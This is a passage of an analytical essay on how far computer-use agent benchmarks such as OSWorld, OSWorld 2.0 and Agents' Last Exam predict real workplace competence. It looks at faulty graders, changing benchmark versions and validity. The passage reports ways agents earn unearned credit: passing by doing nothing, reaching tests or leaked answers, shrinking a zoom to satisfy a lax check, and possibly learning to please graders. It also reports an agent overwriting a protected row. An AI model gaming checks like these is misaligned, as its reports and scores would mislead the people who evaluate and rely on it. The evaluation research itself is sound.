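Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks across many professions, provides more recent evidence about substantial professional work. GPT-6 Astra scores 59.3% on it and Claude Opus 5 scores 55.5%. Programs can verify the results, which makes the test easier to repeat than the Remote Labor Index, but no client decides whether to pay for the work.

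Developers also have evidence from their own staff's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its researchers use agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Success varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks checking on a model's training run, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

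The writer Ramez Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that benchmark-based 80% time horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 41 times as long as the one inside Google (about 9 minutes). METR's formula fits both OpenAI results, the 12-minute 80% horizon and the success rate of almost 50% on tasks that take around three hours, if b is about 0.4. With that value, success falls slowly as tasks get longer but also approaches certainty slowly as they get shorter.

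The exact ratios are open to doubt. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, so they are not METR's measurements. Naam also answers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the agents' success at every task length. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold on its own. At least part of the gap probably reflects the difference between tidy benchmark tasks and tasks that arise in the middle of somebody's work.

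Replacing a worker also has to make financial sense. In the June 2026 runs of *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per attempt and completed 20.6% of workflows, so each completed workflow cost about $350. GPT-5.5 cost about $25 per attempt, or nearly $200 per completed workflow. A person paid $30 an hour would earn $48 for a workflow of median length. Agents have since become more successful, and their costs per success will have changed, but in June a firm would have paid several times more for the agent than for the person, not counting the cost of correcting the agent's failures.

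### One scale for people and agents

With four senses and many benchmarks, it would be convenient to have a single scale of ability on which both people and agents have a place. Item response theory, a family of statistical methods that examiners use to compare candidates who have taken different questions, offers a way to build one. In a simple version, the chance that candidate j succeeds on task i is

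P(j succeeds on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θⱼ − dᵢ)))

where θⱼ is the candidate's ability, dᵢ is the task's difficulty and a sets how sharply success changes with the gap between them. A candidate whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. The software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from the record of who passed what. If some tasks appear in two tests, it can put the candidates for both on one scale.

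METR's curve is the same equation, with log₂ h as ability and log₂ t as difficulty. METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people need, rather than estimating it from the agents' results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that choice by estimating difficulty from the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

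The model assumes that one number can describe a candidate's ability. If agent A has a higher θ than person B, then A must have the better chance of success on every task. Suppose the person has a 95% chance of closing a moving window and the agent has a 10% chance, while the person has a 40% chance of writing a script and the agent has a 95% chance. With a = 1, the person's ability would have to be 5.1 units higher than the agent's to fit the window task, but 3.3 units lower to fit the script task. No single pair of abilities can fit both. The software would still estimate an ability for each, but which estimate was higher would depend on how many window and script tasks the test contained.

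This is less of a problem when all the candidates are AI models, because they tend to find the same things difficult. It matters much more when the scale also includes people. METR's analysis avoids the issue by using people only to measure the tasks. It estimates ability only for the agents, so a time horizon of two hours does not mean that an agent has the same ability as any particular person.

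The units of an ability score also have no fixed meaning. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount of extra heat, but that no measure of AI capability has this property. An ability score can show that one model is ahead of another on the tasks tested, but not that it is twice as capable or halfway to human competence.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou and colleagues replaced the single ability with 18 scales, covering demands such as attention, reasoning, the handling of uncertainty and knowledge of particular subjects. For each scale, a written guide explains what a task requires at each level from 0 to 5. A language model used the guides to rate about 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers compared each tested model's successes with the demands of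 the questions to find the level on each scale at which it succeeded half the time. These levels form a profile of the model's abilities. The researchers also used the demand ratings to predict which new questions a model would get right.

A profile is better for comparing agents with people because it can show that an agent is ahead in technical knowledge but behind in noticing what is missing. The levels describe what the task requires, so in principle researchers could test people on the same scales. However, Zhou and colleagues worked with written questions and answers, and none of their 18 scales measures how well an agent copes when a window moves between the screenshot and the click. Anyone using the method for desktop work would have to add scales.

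### Saying which sense is meant

Whether Claude Opus 4.8 is human-equivalent at computer use depends on which meaning is applied. It completed 83.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, 11 points more than the students, so its score was above human level. But it completed only 20.6% of the workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0*, which typically take a skilled person about an hour and a half, so it could hardly be called equivalent in terms of task length.

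The evidence a decision-maker needs depends on the decision. A firm that wants help with thousands of short, similar forms can rely mostly on success rates, provided the tests use forms like its own. An agency whose editors review every draft might care most about how specialists rate the finished work. A firm that plans not to replace a departing clerk needs evidence about whole jobs, including the parts where the clerk notices a problem and asks someone about it.

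Specifying which meaning of "competence" is intended also exposes a weakness in premise 2. If "equal competence" means only an equal score on the same tasks, the premise is true by definition but uninformative, and premise 4 must then justify the inference from those tasks to the job. If it means the ability to replace a clerk, the premise is informative, but the gap between short tasks and long workflows is strong evidence against it. The argument looks persuasive when "competence" has the narrow meaning in the premise and the broad one in the conclusion. A firm can avoid this mistake by writing out the full claim, which few managers would accept: because Claude Opus 5 completes more two-minute tasks than students new to the software, it can file expense claims as well as an experienced clerk.

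## Errors in the score: broken tasks, faulty graders and changing versions

Premise 3 of the argument for deployment is that the score records real successes. A score can be too high because some graders pass unfinished work, or too low because some tasks are impossible and some graders reject correct work. Developers also run different versions of a benchmark under the same name, so even accurate scores may not be comparable.

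### Flawed and changing tasks

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 repairs, when the best agents scored almost 70%. One reviewer went through all 361 tasks and a second checked a random sample. They judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate they consider normal for an AI benchmark.

Some of these errors favour the agent. In one task, a user with a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The grader checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrinks the sheet to an unreadable 10% passes. Other errors count against the agent. One user asks to see cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the grader requires noon for both days, which the request doesn't mention. In another task, the reference answer to a calculation is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated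 25.27.

Many more instructions are ambiguous but still possible to follow. For example, an agent asked to "align" a text box on a slide could move the box or the text inside it, and the two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. Students in the original human study completed 72% of tasks, so ambiguity made them fail at most 28%. Epoch AI suggests that such ambiguities also affect no more than 28% of tasks, but the share could be higher because students could have guessed right on some ambiguous tasks.

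About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor, and the grader checks for the answer at an exact position in the page's code, so a redesign could make the task impossible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that, before the July repairs, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. This lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points on those 46 tasks and by about 3.5 points on the whole benchmark. The students had taken the test before the websites changed, so the changes lowered later agents' scores but not the students'.

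XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release but still had to repair them. It has kept making corrections since July 2025, and had changed roughly another 10% of the instructions by the time of Epoch AI's review. Epoch AI objects that these ongoing changes are unusual for a fixed benchmark and make scores from different months hard to compare. If an agent fails an impossible task in August and its successor passes the corrected version in November, the score rises even if the successor is no better.

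Leaving the errors uncorrected would do more harm now that agents score so high. Intelligence Indeed's agent, at 90.2%, fails about 35 of the 361 tasks, roughly the number that would be flawed at a 10% error rate. The failed tasks and the flawed tasks need not be the same, since some flawed graders are too lenient and XLANG Lab may have fixed others. Still, with so few failures left, a lead of a few points over another agent could come entirely from flawed tasks.

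### An audit of 150 recorded failures

Reading the tasks shows where a grader could go wrong, but measuring how often it does requires looking at what agents did. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had really failed in 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They used public records of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

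Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently labelled each of the 150 attempts as a genuine failure, correct work that the grader had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. For genuine failures, they also chose a cause. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' labels. These were all 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. The researchers used the human labels for those 104, with a majority vote where the groups differed, and kept the models' shared label for the other 46.

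They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%) and another five were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

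The type of error depends on how the benchmark works. WebArena often compares the agent's answer with a stored text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed all five requested book recommendations. AssistantBench sends agents to the open web, where search engines broke down or blocked them. One OSWorld task requires agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena's graders check the records in a business application directly and made no detectable mistakes in 24 cases, but that is too few to rule out an error rate above 10%.

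Reviewers can reasonably disagree about these verdicts, so the 15.3% is an estimate. On the 104 attempts that everyone reviewed, one model marked 7.7% of the recorded failures as wrong and one human group marked 20.2%. Those attempts are harder to judge than the full sample because they include every case on which the models disagreed. Without screenshots, the two models found only 8 and 6 cases of rejected correct work, instead of 14 and 10. Outsiders are therefore much less able to find errors in a score if the developer publishes it without screenshots.

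Most of the recorded failures were genuine. Dong and colleagues traced 39% of these 122 failures to agents not checking or not responding to what happened on the screen, 35% to poor planning or misread instructions, and only 14% to errors in carrying out a sensible plan, such as clicking in the wrong place. In one case an agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". A firm could catch such failures with a simple program that looks for repeated actions and an unchanged screen, though the program would have to allow for pages that are slow to load.

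### Correcting a score of 75%

Suppose an agent scores 75% on OSWorld, failing 25% of the tasks. In the audit, graders had rejected correct work in 8 of 57 OSWorld failures, or 14%. If the same share of this agent's failures were wrongly rejected, correcting them would add 0.14 × 25 = 3.5 points and bring the score to 78.5%. Leaving out the broken tasks as well would bring it to about 79.2%. Because 57 is a small sample, the true share of wrongly rejected failures could plausibly be from 7% to 25%, which would add 1.8 to 6.3 points.

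The correction is smaller for higher scores. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified and GPT-5.5 at 78.7%. The same calculation adds 2.1 points to the first score and 3.0 to the second. It probably understates the correction for the strongest agents. As an agent improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but faulty graders still reject some of its correct work, so wrong verdicts should make up a growing share of its failures.

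The calculation also goes in only one direction. Dong and colleagues sampled recorded failures alone, so they could not find out how many recorded successes were false. With both kinds of error, the true success rate is

s(1 − q) + (1 − s)f

where s is the reported score, f is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, and q is the share of recorded successes that were really failures. With s at 0.75 and f at 0.14, the two errors cancel if q is 4.7%, which means about 13 false successes among some 271. Nobody knows whether OSWorld has that many, but graders like the one in the zoom task make it possible. The 75% could therefore be too low, too high or about right.

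Correcting the agent's score does not settle the comparison with people either, because similar graders marked the students' work. If 14% of the students' 102 failures were also really successes, the human score rises from 72.4% to 76.2%, and the agent's lead shrinks from 2.6 points to 2.3. But the students' work went through the unrepaired graders, which may have rejected correct work more often. If 22% of the students' failures were really successes, the students would match the agent at 78.5%.

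The rate of false successes is also unknown for the students, and it could be higher or lower than for agents. A student asked to zoom out a little will probably stop at a comfortable size. A model trained on automatically graded tasks may have learned to do whatever graders accept, which is not always what the user wants. A new human study on the repaired tasks could settle this if reviewers also checked a sample of passes and failures from both groups without knowing who did the work.

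### Credit that agents did not earn

To look for inflated scores, Zhu and colleagues studied 17 widely used agent benchmarks and wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers what the benchmark's makers report, including known flaws, statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines.

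Under the items on task validity, benchmark makers should freeze the environment at release, keep the reference answers out of the agent's reach, and ideally write a program that solves each task, to prove the task is possible. Under the items on outcome validity, a grader that inspects files should accept every correct result and check that the agent changed nothing else.

When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, they found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. The clearest case of inflated scores was τ-bench, which tests agents as customer service staff. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checks that the booking is unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed those tasks and scored 38%, while an agent built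 on GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 35%.

Lenient matching of answers raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. KernelBench, a test of programming for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because its tests were too narrow. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could in principle score 100% without doing any of the work, because it had access to the tests. These findings date from 2025, and the benchmarks' makers may have since fixed some of the problems.

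OSWorld has a mild version of the τ-bench problem. About 8% of its tasks are impossible by design, so an agent with no skill could score about 8% by declaring every task impossible.

The checklist can help benchmark makers find errors before release. When Zhu and colleagues applied it to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they reduced overestimation by 33 points. But a benchmark that satisfies every item still has an unknown error rate until someone checks a sample of its grades by hand.

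Leaked answers can inflate scores even when the grader works perfectly. A model may have seen a public benchmark's tasks and answers in training, or an agent with internet access may find them during the test. Epoch AI rated this risk as medium for OSWorld but knew of no agent that had looked up the answers. Benchmark makers can block internet access for some tasks, but not for those that require searching the web. Leaks are a particular problem when comparing agents with people, because the students had not seen the tasks beforehand.

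*OSWORLD 2.0* describes pre-release checks for errors that could make scores too low or too high. Two people completed each task from start to finish, and coding agents then searched for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route could pass if the grader checks only the places along the way.

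### One name, several measurements

Even if every grade were right, two scores from "the same benchmark" might measure different things. In February 2026, Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that describes how it tested the model. According to the change log, it replaced every mention of "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified". The UK AI Security Institute's version of *OSWorld* supports only 246 of the original 369 tasks, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the original or from OSWorld-Verified.

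OSWorld 2.0 has produced more variants in less than six months. The biggest difference is between its two ways of scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives a partial score of 77.9% and a success rate of 41.7%. Every completed workflow earns full credit, so the other 36.2 points came from the 58.3% of workflows that the agent did not complete, which averaged about 62% of the available credit. The value of this partial work to an employer depends on what was missing. An expense claim with 62% of its checkpoints in order might need one more receipt, or it might be for the wrong amount.

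It is easy to mistake a partial score for a success rate. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a "first-attempt success rate" of 70.57% on OSWorld 2.0, but this was almost certainly a partial score. When Anthropic retested the model for the Fable 5.1 card, it reported a partial score of 75.4% and a success rate of 39.6%. A firm that took the original label literally would expect the model to complete about seven workflows in ten instead of four.

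The two measures can also rank agents differently. In the benchmark makers' own runs, when both agents could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% to 48.9%) but a lower success rate (13.0% to 18.2%). Among newer systems, Steel.dev lists Simular's Sai with a partial score of 73.0% and a success rate of 28.25%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.9% and 32.0%. The success rate is more relevant to a firm if nobody will finish the agent's work.

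Faulty graders also affect the success rate more than the partial score, because wrongly rejecting any one of a workflow's 27 or so checkpoints makes the whole workflow count as incomplete. If each check wrongly rejected correct work 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a perfect agent would have a partial score of 99.5% but a success rate of 0.995²⁷, or about 87%. So grading errors could account for part of the gap between the two measures.

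The choice of grading model matters for the same reason. The benchmark's makers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the checks that need judgement, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. These checks account for 11.53% of the credit. If the two models disagreed on a tenth of that credit, always in the same direction, partial scores would move by only about 1.2 points. But a single disputed check could still decide whether a workflow counts as complete.

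The tasks have changed too. The makers published their first results on a June release and released a revised version in August. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the part of the August release that works without internet access. Anthropic used the August release with the makers' later corrections. It also fixed the set-up and grading of some tasks and reported those fixes to the makers. Anthropic warns that the results are "not directly comparable" with those on earlier releases.

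Claude Opus 5 shows how much these choices can matter, because several organisations have published results for it.

| Where the result appears | Conditions | Partial score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 system card | Default settings, average of five runs | 70.6% | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 system card | August release with later fixes to tasks and grading, average of five runs | 75.4% | 39.6% |
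| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra launch page | Offline part of the August release, run by the benchmark's makers | 70.2% | Not given |
| Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, higher entry | Maximum effort, several actions at once | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard, lower entry | Maximum effort, several actions at once | 68.3% | 31.4% |

Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 twice at every level of effort, and two entries with identical labels have success rates of 31% and 44%. The duplication suggests two rounds of testing, perhaps on different releases, but Snorkel AI does not say. A firm considering the model for its expense claims would have no way to tell which rate is closer to what it would get.

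Developers also combine their runs differently. Anthropic averages five runs, while Steel.dev reports that Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three would typically be about 1.7 points above the average, which is more than the one-point gap between Argon and Opus 5 on the offline tasks. Safeguards can also lower a score. When Fable 5.1's safety filters intervened during an OSWorld 2.0 task, Anthropic scored the task as zero.

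A new benchmark version can make progress look like decline. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam at its launch, while Snorkel AI shows its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, leading version 1.1 with 47.5%. The drop is weak evidence about the models' relative ability because they were tested on different versions. Steel.dev does not yet list OSWorld 2.0 results for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

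### What a report has to state

Before anyone can compare two scores, whether they belong to two agents or to an agent and a group of people, the reports behind them have to state:

- the release of the benchmark, and which tasks the testers left out or changed
- whether the figure is a success rate or a partial score
- which grader they used, including any model that made judgements, and how often it is wrong about both failures and successes
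- the exact model and harness, including the effort setting, step limit, tools and any safety filters (for people, their experience, time and permitted help)
- the number of runs, whether the figure is their average or the best of them, and its margin of error
- who ran the test and when, and where others can inspect the attempts, with screenshots

When two models were tested under different conditions, a third model tested under both can help compare their scores. Fable 5.1's partial score is 77.9% and Astra's is 72.6%, but Anthropic and OpenAI used different tasks and grading. Opus 5 scored 75.4% under Anthropic's conditions and 70.2% under those OpenAI used, a difference of 5.2 points. Subtracting 5.2 points from Fable 5.1's score gives 72.7%, practically the same as Astra's. This assumes that Anthropic's conditions raised both Claude models' scores by the same amount, which they may not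 have done. Only a run of Fable 5.1 and Astra on the same tasks with the same grader would show which is ahead.

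## Whether benchmark success predicts competence at work

Premise 4 of the argument for deployment is that success on the benchmark's tasks predicts success in the job. Accurate grading cannot establish this. An agent may really have completed 83% of OSWorld's tasks and still be bad at expense claims, which take longer, use different software and go wrong in different ways.

### Content, construct and predictive validity

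Psychologists face the same problem when an employer uses a two-hour test to predict years of job performance. They distinguish three kinds of validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) applies to agent benchmarks.

Content validity is how well a benchmark's tasks cover the work that its score is supposed to represent. OSWorld's tasks all run on Ubuntu, mostly in free programs, and the median task takes six actions. None requires submitting an expense claim, so the benchmark's content validity is low for this firm.

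Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure, such as skill with graphical interfaces. Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to test whether a score reflects it by working out what else should be true of somebody who has the ability, then checking. For example, an agent with general desktop skill should still be able to complete tasks when the menus look different. NVIDIA's *OSWorld-Pro* benchmark includes 79 tasks that run on unusual versions of Linux and unusual desktop designs. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 60.8% of these, compared with 81.7% of the tasks that required four or more applications. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the unusual desktops (78.5%) than on the multi-application tasks (70.6%). The comparison is rough because the tasks differ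 as well as the desktops, but Sonnet 5's skill seems to depend more on familiar surroundings than GPT-5.6 Sol's does.

Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance, measured separately. To test it, the firm could note several agents' OSWorld scores, have each agent file claims for three months, and see whether the agents with higher scores had more claims accepted.

A weak correlation in such a trial would not prove the benchmark useless. Suppose the correlation across all agents is r, but the OSWorld scores of the agents in the trial are only u times as spread out as those of agents in general. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the trial will be

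ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If benchmark scores correlate with performance at work at r = 0.7 when the scores have a spread of 20 points, the correlation falls to about 0.15 when the spread is only 3 points (u = 0.15). The leading agents on OSWorld-Verified all score between 83% and 90%. The benchmark could therefore be good for ruling out weak agents but almost no help in choosing among the best ones.

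Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in 1989 that evidence about content and prediction is all evidence about what a score means. He also named two ways a test can go wrong. It can leave out part of the ability, as a typing test without punctuation does, which he called construct underrepresentation. The score can also depend on something other than the ability, such as how well someone can read a typing test in tiny print, which he called construct-irrelevant variance.

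Both faults are common in AI. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many benchmarks were meant to measure something vague or disputed, such as reasoning, and only 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Some also tested an unrelated skill, so a model might solve a logic puzzle but lose the mark for presenting the answer in the wrong format. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers define what they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it and explain why the score supports their claim.

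### What OSWorld measures

Epoch AI found that almost half the tasks in OSWorld, which appears to test whether an agent can work a desktop by sight and mouse, require little of that skill. About 15% need only a terminal, a window for typed commands. One such task is to install an extension in a code editor, which takes a single command. In a further 30%, the agent can replace most of the clicking with commands and short Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in a block of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can change the file with a few lines of code, and the grader will accept the result.

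Agents that have tools for running code score considerably higher than those limited to the screen. Epoch AI saw agents without such tools download software packages to run code, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when it had to collect contact details from several documents into a table.

This leaves considerable doubt about interface skill. Claude Opus 5 scored 83.4% overall. If it completed all of the 45% of tasks that scripts can largely handle, its success rate on the rest was (83.4 − 45)/55, or about 70%. That is the lowest rate consistent with its score, since any failures on the scriptable tasks would mean a higher rate on the others.

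If OSWorld is supposed to measure interface skill, allowing scripts is a defect, because part of the score then depends on programming. But an employer who wants the blank cells filled probably doesn't care how the agent fills them. For that employer, a score earned partly with scripts is fair evidence that the agent can get computer work done, and forbidding scripts would make the test less realistic.

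Which view is right depends on where the agent will work. The firm's expense claims go through an old portal that may be usable only through the screen, so its managers should discount successes that relied on scripts. A firm that wants spreadsheets cleaned up doesn't have that reason to discount them, though a script can still produce the right values and damage something else. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* workflow, the agent had to add approved purchases to a workbook, and GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row when it edited the code inside the file directly.

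Ambiguous instructions raise a similar question. The OSWorld task about aligning text boxes also refers to "the first textbox" on several slides, but on two of them the boxes are grouped, so the phrase could mean the top box or the whole group. In another task, a user complains that Chrome always opens at an unwanted website and asks, "What should I do?" The agent has to realise that the user wants the setting changed, even though the question only asks for advice. Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often guessing what the instructions meant was by far the hardest part of a task.

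Interpreting vague requests is part of office work. The reviewers also found the instructions less ambiguous the more they knew about the usual standards for slides, images or code, so a good guess partly reflects professional knowledge. But a new clerk who was unsure about the text boxes could ask, while an agent in OSWorld has no user to ask and can do well by guessing boldly. The same habit could be expensive at work if the agent guesses which account to charge.

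### The exam argument

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's results on professional exams, including a simulated bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that such exams overemphasise what language models are good at. A lawyer's job, they remarked in a passage that Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, quotes, is not "to answer bar exam questions all day". Their objection suggests a more general argument:

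1. An exam tests only some of the skills that a job requires.
2. People who have the tested skills usually have the untested ones too.
3. In models, the tested skills are a poorer guide to the untested ones.

Therefore, passing the exam is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a person.

Few people would dispute the first premise. The second is a tendency with many exceptions, but examiners rely on it all the time. A bar exam doesn't need to check whether candidates can remember yesterday's conversation or notice that a client is upset, because nearly all of them can. Nobody hiring a clerk tests whether the applicant can close a window that drifts across the screen. The third premise was easy to believe in 2023, and it still had some support in June 2026, when the agents OSWorld 2.0 tested could write code and edit spreadsheets but could not close the drifting window.

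The usual reply is that models' skills are correlated too. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single underlying factor accounted for most of the variation in models' scores across standard benchmarks. Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into one capabilities index largely because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. This correlation may well extend to skills that benchmarks don't test.

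The reply has some force, but a correlation shows only which model is likely to be better at the untested skill, not how good either model is. Suppose people always score 5 percentage points lower at work than on the test, and agents 40 points lower. The test predicts perfectly within each group, yet a score of 80% means 75% at work for a person and 40% for an agent. Test specialists call this differential prediction. Anyone who uses experience with people to convert an agent's score into job performance will get the wrong answer, however strong the correlation among agents.

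The OSWorld-Pro results contain a real example of both points. MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, scores 75.2% on OSWorld, 8 points behind Claude Opus 5, but only 28.9% on OSWorld-Pro, 47 points behind. OSWorld puts the two models in the right order but does not show how far apart they are on longer tasks. MiniMax M3's OSWorld score is also slightly above the students' 72.4%. It is hard to imagine a student who could do three-quarters of OSWorld's tasks managing so few of the longer ones, although nobody has tested this.

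The correlation is also weaker among models of similar strength, for the same reason it would be weak in the firm's trial. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, tested 35 model configurations on simple business tasks with files and databases. Newer generations of the Llama and Qwen models did not always beat older ones, though their benchmark scores suggested they should. Kamiwaza has an interest in promoting its own benchmark, and the models were mostly small and from 2024 and 2025.

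Narayanan and Kapoor also worried about memorisation. GPT-4 could regularly solve easy programming puzzles that a competition website had published before 5 September 2021, but solved none of those they tried from after that date. New questions can fix this problem of leaked answers, but questions of the same kind would still leave the untested skills untested.

The exam argument is a sound reason not to treat an agent's score like a person's, but it doesn't justify ignoring the score. The argument also gets weaker as researchers test more of the skills that people have without trying.

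### What goes wrong on realistic tasks

OSWorld 2.0 tests several of those skills. It labels each workflow with the difficulties it contains, and 43 of the 108 workflows require the agent to work out something unstated. To find out which difficulties cause failures, it also records whether the agent handled each one, failed because of it, or never reached it in runs by three models. The last category is separate because an agent that gets stuck on the first page has not shown that it would ignore an email arriving an hour later.

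Agents were weakest at recovering unstated facts, keeping track of many items, reconciling conflicting sources and noticing changes. The purchase-order workflow, in which GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row, involves most of these. While the agent is reading one request, a colleague's chat message overrides an earlier rule. A later correction changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 left the protected row alone but missed a colleague's approval for one purchase. Agents often kept following the plan they had made before the new messages arrived.

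The expense claim went wrong for a different reason. Opus 4.7 found most of the evidence and worked through the portal, but over hundreds of steps it lost details it had found early on, and it submitted the claim with some wrong daily allowances and attachments. A final check against the receipts might have caught the errors, but verification took up only 9.8% of the agents' activity. No model spent more than 7% on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. These percentages are limited evidence on their own, since a careful worker who makes few mistakes also spends little time on repairs, but these agents made many mistakes.

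Messick's idea of underrepresentation would predict such failures. In a two-minute task, nearly everything the agent needs is in the instruction or on the screen, and the agent has little time to forget it. Agents could therefore improve a great deal on the original OSWorld without getting any better at remembering, checking or noticing changes.

Agents have got better at the longer work too. In June, the best agent completed 20.6% of the workflows, while Claude Opus 5's two results at maximum effort on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard are 31.4% and 44.3%. The analysis of why agents fail covers older models, so today's agents may fail for other reasons. It also rests on few examples of some difficulties, with only ten workflows that change while the agent is working and only six that test whether it asks the user for help.

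Even those six use a simulated user. Caban describes a study in which Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Switching simulators changed agents' success rates by up to 9 points. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better on moderately hard ones. The effect on OSWorld 2.0's overall score must be small, because so few workflows depend on the user, but a firm whose work is mainly dealing with people should be wary of it.

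#### Progress within a task

OSWorld-Pro measures how far an agent gets before it fails. Its 305 tasks average 9.2 subgoals each, and the agent must complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. Annotators spent more than 5,000 hours labelling agents' actions step by step, and NVIDIA's researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the runs in the main comparison. The model agreed with the human labels on 94.1% of subgoals, close to the 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, so the researchers relied on people for that.

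The main score is the percentage of tasks in which the agent completed every feasible subgoal. Claude Opus 4.8 leads with 77.7%, followed by its successor, Claude Opus 5, at 75.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 74.8%. The gap between the two Opus models is six tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of all feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%, a difference that doesn't appear in the headline figures. If every task had the same number of subgoals, GPT-5.6 Sol would have completed about 73% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus 5 about 41%. An employee finishing the failed tasks would usually have less left to do after GPT-5.6 Sol than after Opus 5, provided that the completed part was easy to identify.

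Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on an impossible subgoal before giving up, compared with 17.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39.8 for Claude Sonnet 5. But it sometimes took steps unrelated to the goal, including 59 in a row in one task. It eventually completed every subgoal in that task, so a test that graded only the result would have given the run a perfect score.

#### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim to measure professional competence, stating that an agent that passes "demonstrates readiness to carry out sustained, economically valuable work in that profession". More than 250 experts helped to build the benchmark, many by contributing projects that had taken them days or weeks. Agents work in the software that professionals use, and a program compares their output with a reference they cannot see. To limit leaks, the makers published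 only 150 of the first 1,490 tasks.

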